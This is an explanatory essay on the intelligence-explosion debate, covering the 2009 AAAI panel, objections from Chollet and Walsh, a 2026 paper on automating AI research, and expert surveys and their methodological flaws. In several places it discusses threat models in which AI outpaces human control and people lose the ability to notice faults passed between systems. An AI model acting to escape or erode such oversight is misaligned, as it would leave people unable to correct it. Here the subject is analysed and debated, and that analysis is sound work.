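AAAI's president asked 25 people to study the long-term effects of AI on society, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chairs. Almost all were established AI researchers, and nobody came from the Singularity Institute or from Bostrom's institute in Oxford. AAAI's published description of the study lists Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity among the ideas that prompted it.

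After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, a technique for altering genetic material. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), played down the comparison. The biologists had faced urgent decisions and had recently paused some of their experiments, while AI researchers openly described the pace of their field as somewhat disappointing.

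The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over machines. The group that studied these fears advised AAAI to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to direct attention to problems people could act on sooner. Other members suggested examples of such problems, including protecting privacy and preparing for criminals who use AI.

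Horvitz and Selman gave no probability and did not explain why the members felt so comfortable, so outsiders had little to check. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. That request is in tension with the advice to reassure people, since it is hard to know that something is unlikely before agreeing on what it is. The panel's members did agree, however, that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and much of AI safety research now has that aim.

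About five years later, in slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. He added that "a good fraction" of AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on methods for reasoning, searching and planning that needed a description of the world from some other source. No reliable source existed, and Selman noted that even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove "blind". Once perception worked, the older methods became more useful. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was responsible for much of the improvement. The field had not predicted this, and many researchers had given up on neural networks.

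This is good evidence that AI was advancing faster than the experts expected. It is much weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because people had made all the improvements. Selman's account even lends sceptics some support, because it shows that good ideas alone had not been enough. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but succeeded only once researchers had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

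Selman also listed abilities that machines might or might not gain, such as the common sense to work out that when a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", "it" refers to the table. Language models now answer such questions easily. Selman saw no agreement about what to do next. He thought the biologists' task had been easier because they could contain or ban particular experiments, whereas AI researchers would find it hard to restrict a method that also had many ordinary uses.

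### The objections of Chollet and Walsh

Some researchers remained unpersuaded despite rapid progress. In 2017, François Chollet, then a Google engineer known for Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, published an influential essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is always suited to a particular body, environment and culture, so improving the "brain" alone soon stops helping.

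Chollet used very intelligent people as evidence. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he wrote that nothing suggests a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than one with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124. Chollet estimated that about 50,000 living people have scores of at least 170, and asked how many of them would solve any problem a tenth as important as the one Watson solved.

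This argument leaves out how rare such people are: more than 3,000 times as many people reach 130 as reach 170. Even if each person at 170 were a hundred times as likely to make a great discovery, the larger group would make over thirty times as many. A list of famous scientists with moderately high scores therefore can't show that further intelligence brings no benefit. Human scores also cover a narrow range, and Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and people suggests that larger differences can matter a great deal.

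Chollet also pointed out that no single human brain has designed a mind more intelligent than itself. Inventions come from civilisation as a whole, with each person adding a little. This argument resembles Hanson's case against a lone machine in a basement. It is strong against that scenario but weaker against a company that runs millions of copies of an AI system, gives them the whole scientific literature and lets them build on one another's results.

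Chollet's most important objection was that civilisation already improves itself and shows no sign of exploding. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his conclusion that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so in practice they improve along a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Crivello replies that civilisation's improvement has already become exponential. Both can find support, depending on what they measure. Economic output and computing power have grown exponentially, but Chollet thought computers had become only incrementally more useful since 1992. Thorstad's comparison of chess ratings with computing power also depends on the choice of measure.

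Civilisation is also an imperfect test, because its researchers have had much the same brains throughout, whereas the loop Good described would improve the researchers themselves. Bottlenecks could still stop such a loop, and both Chollet and the economists are asking whether they would.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky set out only to test whether Chollet's arguments were valid. He wrote that even if an explosion is impossible, people should not accept bad arguments for that conclusion. By the same reasoning, the failure of some of Chollet's arguments does not make an explosion likely.

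Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, gave a different list of objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He accepted that machines might surpass people but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. One objection was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it. A speech recogniser can become excellent at recognising speech without becoming any better at designing speech recognisers. This objection applies to most AI systems and also bears on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. It applies less clearly to systems that write AI software and run AI experiments, because improving AI is their task.

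Walsh also saw no reason why the human level should be a special tipping point. Proponents can answer that it matters because people currently do AI research, so a machine roughly as good as they are could take over the work.

Another of his objections came from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly problems become harder as they grow. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more items in the same time. Even exponential improvement in machines would then achieve little. The argument holds for exact solutions in the hardest cases, but people do not solve such problems exactly either, and a machine could far surpass them with better approximations.

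Neither man has clearly changed his mind about an explosion. Mind Matters quoted the title of Chollet's essay in 2018 as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", while more recent researchers cite it under a more cautious title, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build general AI, but this need not be a reversal, because a person can expect very capable machines and still expect them to improve at a steady pace.

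### What 25 researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines how researchers think about these arguments. It is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and all took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the participants worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

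| View | Participants |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the gravest and most urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical limits give reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 |
| Computing power may be a limit | 11 |
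| AI systems could not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

At least 11 people must have both ranked automated research among the gravest risks and expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. A person can reasonably hold both views, either by worrying about an explosion they think improbable or by expecting automated research to be dangerous even if progress never runs away. The question about risk also concerned AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which is far less than an explosion. The figure of 20 therefore does not mean that 20 people expect an explosion.

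Participants largely agreed that AI would become very good at writing code, then carry out parts of research projects, and finally do whole projects unaided. Their predictions diverged after that. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, since much of it is a search through possible settings for a model. A doctoral student disagreed, and thought that language models would not produce the rare ideas that change a field. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise such ideas in advance, and a model that learns from typical research may learn to produce more of it.

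Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. Participants attributed this difference partly to workplace incentives. At the labs, leaders encouraged staff to discuss self-improvement, and people had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. One professor said that in universities, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another participant said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought they might fear losing funding.

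The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attributes this caution to the field's history. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), he recalls a 2017 meeting, again at Asilomar, where a stranger sat down beside him and immediately asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He and the other academics avoided such talk. Earlier researchers had promised too much, and the field had learned from the "AI winters" that followed to value rigorous results over predictions.

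The labs also have distorting incentives. Sceptical participants noted that companies which depend on investors gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, and others said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Each group's possible biases don't settle which one is right. Lab researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but outsiders can't check what they have seen unless the companies publish it.

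The sample can't show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who had never thought about the question, or who considered it silly, were unlikely to be invited or to accept. Large surveys reach such people but reveal less of their reasoning. Some participants may also have changed their minds since the interviews, which took place more than a year ago.

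The coding of answers into categories is another weakness. Field identified the themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team had Claude sort the transcripts for the charts, although its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose future the participants were discussing. Some counts are also inconsistent. The summary reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use. The chart on whether companies would do so shows that half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected it. The two questions may have differed slightly, but the gap is large enough that small differences between groups deserve little weight.

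### How the subject entered conferences

While academics hesitated to discuss an intelligence explosion, many were already working on parts of the self-improvement loop. Field and colleagues recruited some of their participants from an earlier workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, on foundation models that improve without human supervision. In 2026 recursive self-improvement got its own workshop, which Field and colleagues say was titled "AI with Recursive Self Improvement" and hosted by ICML, another leading conference in the field.

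Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, and they often accept unfinished or speculative work. A workshop on the subject shows that organisers thought enough people wanted to discuss it, not that the wider field endorsed its premise. Reviewers for a workshop at a leading conference also approved a paper by an automated system that had carried out the whole project, from choosing the idea to writing up the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* presents this as an early proof of concept but notes that workshops can be somewhat less strict than the main conference.

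Researchers who treat self-improvement as an engineering problem have produced some of the clearer definitions that the 2009 panellists wanted. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* defines the "improver" as the mechanism that proposes changes to a system, evaluates them and decides which to keep. Self-improvement is then recursive only if the improver itself gets better. Walsh had drawn much the same distinction, but an experiment could test the survey's version.

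Even so, researchers disagree about what the use of AI in AI research shows. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see useful tools in work that people direct, much like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Both views are consistent with AI speeding up research while people still make the main decisions. Their predictions differ only as people make fewer of those decisions.

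### The paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and urged governments to prepare. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create deep learning, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Others worked at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

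Two of the paper's authors, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, had sat on the 2009 panel. Horvitz had then co-signed a report advising scientists to reassure the public, and he now joined a call for heads of government to prepare urgently. This contrast does not show how far the whole field has moved, because AAAI had appointed its panel to consider a question, whereas people who sign a paper already agree with it.

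The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is milder than Good's because it doesn't specify a final level of intelligence or require endless growth. The paper focuses on software because a company can start using a better AI system almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

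They first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's models, and that the company would use all of its computing power to run models, leaving none for customers.

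The authors then ask whether such a workforce could overcome the obstacles to faster progress. Their evidence on diminishing returns comes mainly from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at that level after full automation and no other obstacle slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

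They are frank about what could get in the way:

- **Computing power.** The authors rely on Whitfill and Wu, whose conflicting estimates leave open whether a fixed stock of chips would prevent a software-driven explosion.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can make their own training data in mathematics and coding, where they can check the results, but biology may require slow experiments.
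- **Tasks that resist automation.** Theory suggests that fast enough automation could overcome them. There is no good evidence about which tasks they will be.
- **Time.** A training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without repeating the whole run, but it is unclear how far that can go.

They conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, though gains are not yet large enough to start one. The main evidence of recent change is company data on how much research AI already does.

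An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years, but the authors see three ways it would increase danger. First, harmful uses of AI might advance faster than defences. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. Second, as AI takes over the research, people might lose the knowledge and opportunity to notice faults, which a system could pass on to its successors. Third, a company or government with a small lead might turn it into overwhelming power.

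Their proposals for governments respond to the shortage of evidence and time. Companies would report how much of their research AI performs, how fast efficiency improves and how they divide spending between people and computing. Outside auditors might work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments would also prepare ways to limit how fast capabilities rise, to stop particular research jobs in data centres and to verify international agreements. They would plan for emergencies and strengthen legal checks on their own use of AI. The authors recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

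### Objections to the paper

The paper's own calculations have some weaknesses. The year-and-a-half figure depends on both the ratio, *r*, and the difference between λ, the parameter for the benefit of extra researchers, and β, the parameter for the growing difficulty of ideas. The paper averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, yet the paper lists duplicated effort among the obstacles. Halving both numbers leaves *r* unchanged but nearly doubles the time until progress is ten times as fast, from about 17 months to about 32.

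The uncertainty about *r* is larger still. Two of the three ranges behind the central estimates include values below 1, where progress would slow down. The authors add that the estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly and because some improvements help only in very large models. They may also be too low, because most ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill found that all their central values fell below 1 once they allowed for computing power. The tenfold acceleration is therefore best read as an illustration of what could happen if computing power proves a weak bottleneck.

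The paper also provides less independent support than its list of authors suggests. Davidson, Daniel Eth and the economist Anton Korinek helped write earlier models that it relies on, and several others work for companies that benefit if people expect AI to improve rapidly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects the idea to the AI boom and points out that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. His essay does not respond to the paper, but the concern about commercial motives applies to it. Conitzer doubts that companies would advertise how much damage their products might do, and thinks many employees who give warnings are sincere. The paper also calls for inspections and limits that would burden those same companies, which suggests that its purpose was not only to raise share prices.

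Other sceptics question the urgency. The day before the paper appeared, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that no explosion is imminent. The economist Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), suspects that this is the wrong question for AI safety, although almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco centres on it. The paper partly supports his doubt, accepting that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulations take time. But many of its proposals, such as reporting incidents and preparing medical defences, would be useful whether or not an explosion happens.

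Conitzer found a more basic problem with setting conditions for going ahead, which is that people imagine different outcomes. In October 2026 he joined a working group at a meeting on AI safety that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Members proposed everything from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that some expected a more powerful version of today's AI, others machines that act freely in the physical world, and others minds whose ideas people could not understand. Better computer security would help with the first but do little about the third. The paper acknowledges a related difficulty in its notes, which call a precise test for an explosion "tricky" and leave it to future work, although some panellists had asked for a better definition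 17 years earlier.

He also examined the common claim that companies or countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by going ahead but all end up worse off. In his model, two parties each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1, and each attempt causes both parties an expected damage *d*. The result depends on the size of *d* and on whether a second attempt adds to the damage.

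| Expected damage | A second attempt doubles the damage | A second attempt adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| *d* below ½ | Both go ahead and both gain | Both go ahead and both gain |
| *d* between ½ and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both go ahead and both gain |
| *d* above 1 | Each does better by holding back, whatever the other does | Each does best by doing what the other does |

Conitzer compares the last case to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too, but both would be safer if neither did. Two parties in that position have no reason to break an agreement as long as each trusts the other to keep it, so the verification methods the paper asks governments to develop could be enough to make restraint last. Verification would not be enough in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each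 side would still gain by going ahead unless the agreement also carried a penalty.

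## What surveys of experts measure and find

Anyone surveying researchers to find out how many expect an intelligence explosion has to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers, and each decision can change the main result.

Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed opinion on human-level AI in 2009, and Bostrom ran a survey with Anders Sandberg in 2011. Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reprints the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in the field. They wanted the results for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and admitted that the answers would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied, so they urged people to take part "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

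In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared old predictions about AI and concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed. The correction removed one reason to doubt that experts were worth asking, but it did not show that they predict well.

### Three questions about an explosion

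Katja Grace of AI Impacts later led the largest survey of AI researchers so far, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The team emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 18,500 people received the email in October 2023, and 2,778 (15%) answered. The team offered each person $50 and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that the invitation would not mainly attract people with strong opinions.

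Three of the questions concerned an intelligence explosion and came from a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). To keep the survey short, the team gave each participant at most one of the three, so about 300 people answered each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording.

| Question | Answers | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
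| "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" | 299 | "About even chance (41–60%)" |
| How likely is it that "the rate of global technological improvement" will rise dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten"? | 298 | 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| How likely is "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions"? | 282 | 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

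According to the argument in the first question, if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself. "Over a short period (less than 5 years)", this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". For the other two questions, participants had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, and the years count from that point. Under the survey's definition, high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

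The meaning of an answer depends on the question's wording. A person can agree that a loop "could" speed up technology tenfold and still doubt that it will. In the third question, "vastly better" also covers a machine that is only vastly cheaper, so a high answer isn't necessarily a forecast of superintelligence. The first two questions are about technology in general. Someone who expects AI software to improve rapidly while factories and clinical trials slow progress elsewhere should therefore give a low answer to both, even though this person expects an intelligence explosion as the September 2026 paper defines it.

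### Two headlines from one set of answers

AI Impacts published all the answers to the first question:

| Answer | Share of the 299 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reported in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53% of respondents thought an explosion at least 50% likely, a figure that is the sum of the top three rows. The article was written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Grace and colleagues wrote that "the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion", though that participant gave it substantial credence.

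The median, or middle answer, is near the lower end of the "about even" category, because the two lowest categories hold 47% of the answers and the three lowest hold 71%. If the answers in that category were evenly spread, the median would be about 43%, slightly less than an even chance of an explosion.

The 53% figure may overstate how many respondents gave the argument even odds or better, because it includes everyone who chose "about even", a category that starts at a probability of 41%. If half of those people had a number below 50% in mind, the share would fall to about 41% of respondents. The figure is also based on 299 people, not the full 2,778, so chance alone could have shifted it by about six percentage points either way. A sceptical writer could use the same table to report that 47% thought the argument unlikely to be right and only 29% thought it likely.

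The more cautious statement about the median participant relies on all three questions. It fits the low answers for the first two years after high-level machine intelligence, but not the answers for thirty years. The median participant gave an 80% chance that technology would by then be improving about ten times as fast, and a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession. Whether the median participant expects an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the change must happen to count as one. A chart in the published paper pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%, the reverse of what participants saw.

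These medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the thirty-year answer to the last question rose from 50% to 60% after 2016. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers then expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier than before, but their views on what would follow it hardly changed. Some change could have been missed, because the median answer to the first question can shift by almost twenty points and stay in the same category.

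### Why all tasks come decades before all jobs

Grace and colleagues forecast dates by asking half the participants how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. They asked the other half how likely the event was to be possible within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

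For high-level machine intelligence, that year was 2047. Other participants answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their date was 2116. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that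 people may picture physical work when they read about jobs but not when they read about tasks. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

The two forecasts are much closer at 10% probability than at 50%. The average curves reach 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for jobs, so most of the gap at 50% comes from participants who think full automation is very far away. Averaging gives these participants a lot of influence over the 50% date. If a third of participants see almost no chance of full automation this century, the rest must average 75% before the combined curve reaches 50%.

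Another result suggests that participants did not connect the questions. They expected machines to do every human task before machines could fully replace AI researchers. That order makes little sense as a forecast, and it fits poorly with a theory in which machines speed up AI research.

The form of the question also changed the forecast date. People asked to give years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and job questions into one forecast and showing the range covering the middle half of individual answers. That seems more honest than quoting 2047 alone, though it does not show which question the participants understood better.

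### What evidence would change forecasters' minds

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts on AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) how they would react to particular evidence.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The measure of progress was "effective compute", which combines computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

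| Assumed evidence | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical |

The RE-Bench result would have changed few people's views because many already expected it by 2027. METR concluded that the month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. If so, almost all of the change in views would come from the superforecasters.

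The experts' median answer, oddly, rose only from 20% to 20.5% when they imagined AI succeeding at month-long research projects, but went above 50% when they imagined a panel agreeing that AI could replace researchers. A single person whose estimate rose by half a point would be treating success at the projects as almost worthless evidence. Perhaps the experts thought the projects left out something that a panel would notice. But the median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one or two people can move it a long way. METR calls the results only suggestive, and its experts were not a representative sample.

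The two groups disagreed about what acceleration would do to society, and no evidence in the survey resolved the disagreement. The survey asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed AI progress was three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes anyway.

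### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public answer regular rounds of questions over three years. Many of their answers can be checked later, so the institute will be able to find out who forecasts well.

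One of its first results, reported in November 2025, needed correcting. The experts had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario, but the institute reported the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

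Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal calculated how much a predicted share and a probability could differ. An expert might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. That expert should predict a share of 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicts a share of 23% thinks rapid progress is only about 4% likely.

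The institute changed its wording in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The experts' own beliefs are still unclear, because some of them probably misread the question in the same way. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted doing so. The institute's researchers defended the format by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. They also said that their main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted both points but suggested also asking for the experts' own probabilities, which would have avoided the problem.

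Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario described a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The lack of a lower option may have led people to report higher expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

At least one of the panel's forecasts has already proved much too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only fifteen problems, so 33% meant solving five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had between them already solved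 three. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three other tests.

A forecast from the following spring may also prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task, measured in human expert time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3 hours for the public. On 8 May, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the experts' median and just above the public's. Underestimating progress on such tests is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, though it does not prove the panel wrong about an explosion.

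The panel's median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. For this panel, AGI means a system on sale that can outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a stricter standard, the top human performance.

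These years apply only if a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and experts put the chance of that at 80%. Someone whose forecasts matched the medians would therefore see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The comparison covers only people who answered both times, so it shows individuals changing their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* points out that when a survey draws a new sample each time, the average can move because different people answered.

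### How much comes from date, sample and wording

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with AI safety and other existential risks gave forecasts before a private meeting, the Summit on Existential Security. Their median date for AGI was much earlier than in the other surveys.

| Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Median or combined date |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
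| AI authors, October 2023 | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 |

The survey of AI authors gives the clearest measurement of how wording affects forecasts, because random subsets of the same group answered different questions in the same month. Asking about all jobs instead of all tasks changed the forecast date by 69 years. The effect of time was smaller but still large. In the fourteen months to October 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all jobs.

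The safety leaders and the LEAP experts answered within about three months of each other, so the difference between their dates must come mostly from who was asked and how the questions were worded. The leaders' definition of AGI includes physical jobs, which should have made their date later, since robots may take longer than software. But the LEAP definition should have made the panel's date later too, because it requires that AGI be on sale and that most of the panel agree it exists. Even so, a gap of 17 years suggests that the choice of people matters a great deal. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its dangers, and critics of the February survey said the organisers mostly invited people who shared their outlook.

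Samples differ even more on risk. The safety leaders' median for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. AI authors gave a median of 5% for a similar outcome with no deadline. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of that question was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the contrast mainly to who chose to attend, but also mentions the changed wording, the use of answer ranges and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

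Wording can have an even larger effect on estimates of small risks. In a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute that Bouchard cites, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage and one in 15 million among those who answered with odds after seeing the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues note that the participants were not AI experts, whose answers may be less affected by wording.

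Journalists rarely mentioned any of this. In January 2024, many reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed the claim. The survey question behind the figure had grouped extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive.

The groups surveyed have different kinds of expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little contact with the main ideas of AI safety. The safety leaders know those ideas well, but many of them chose their work because they already found the ideas convincing. The survey of AI authors also underrepresented people from companies, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If company researchers see a clearer path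 to automated AI research, as most of those in the 25 interviews did, the survey may understate how many people in the field expect an intelligence explosion.

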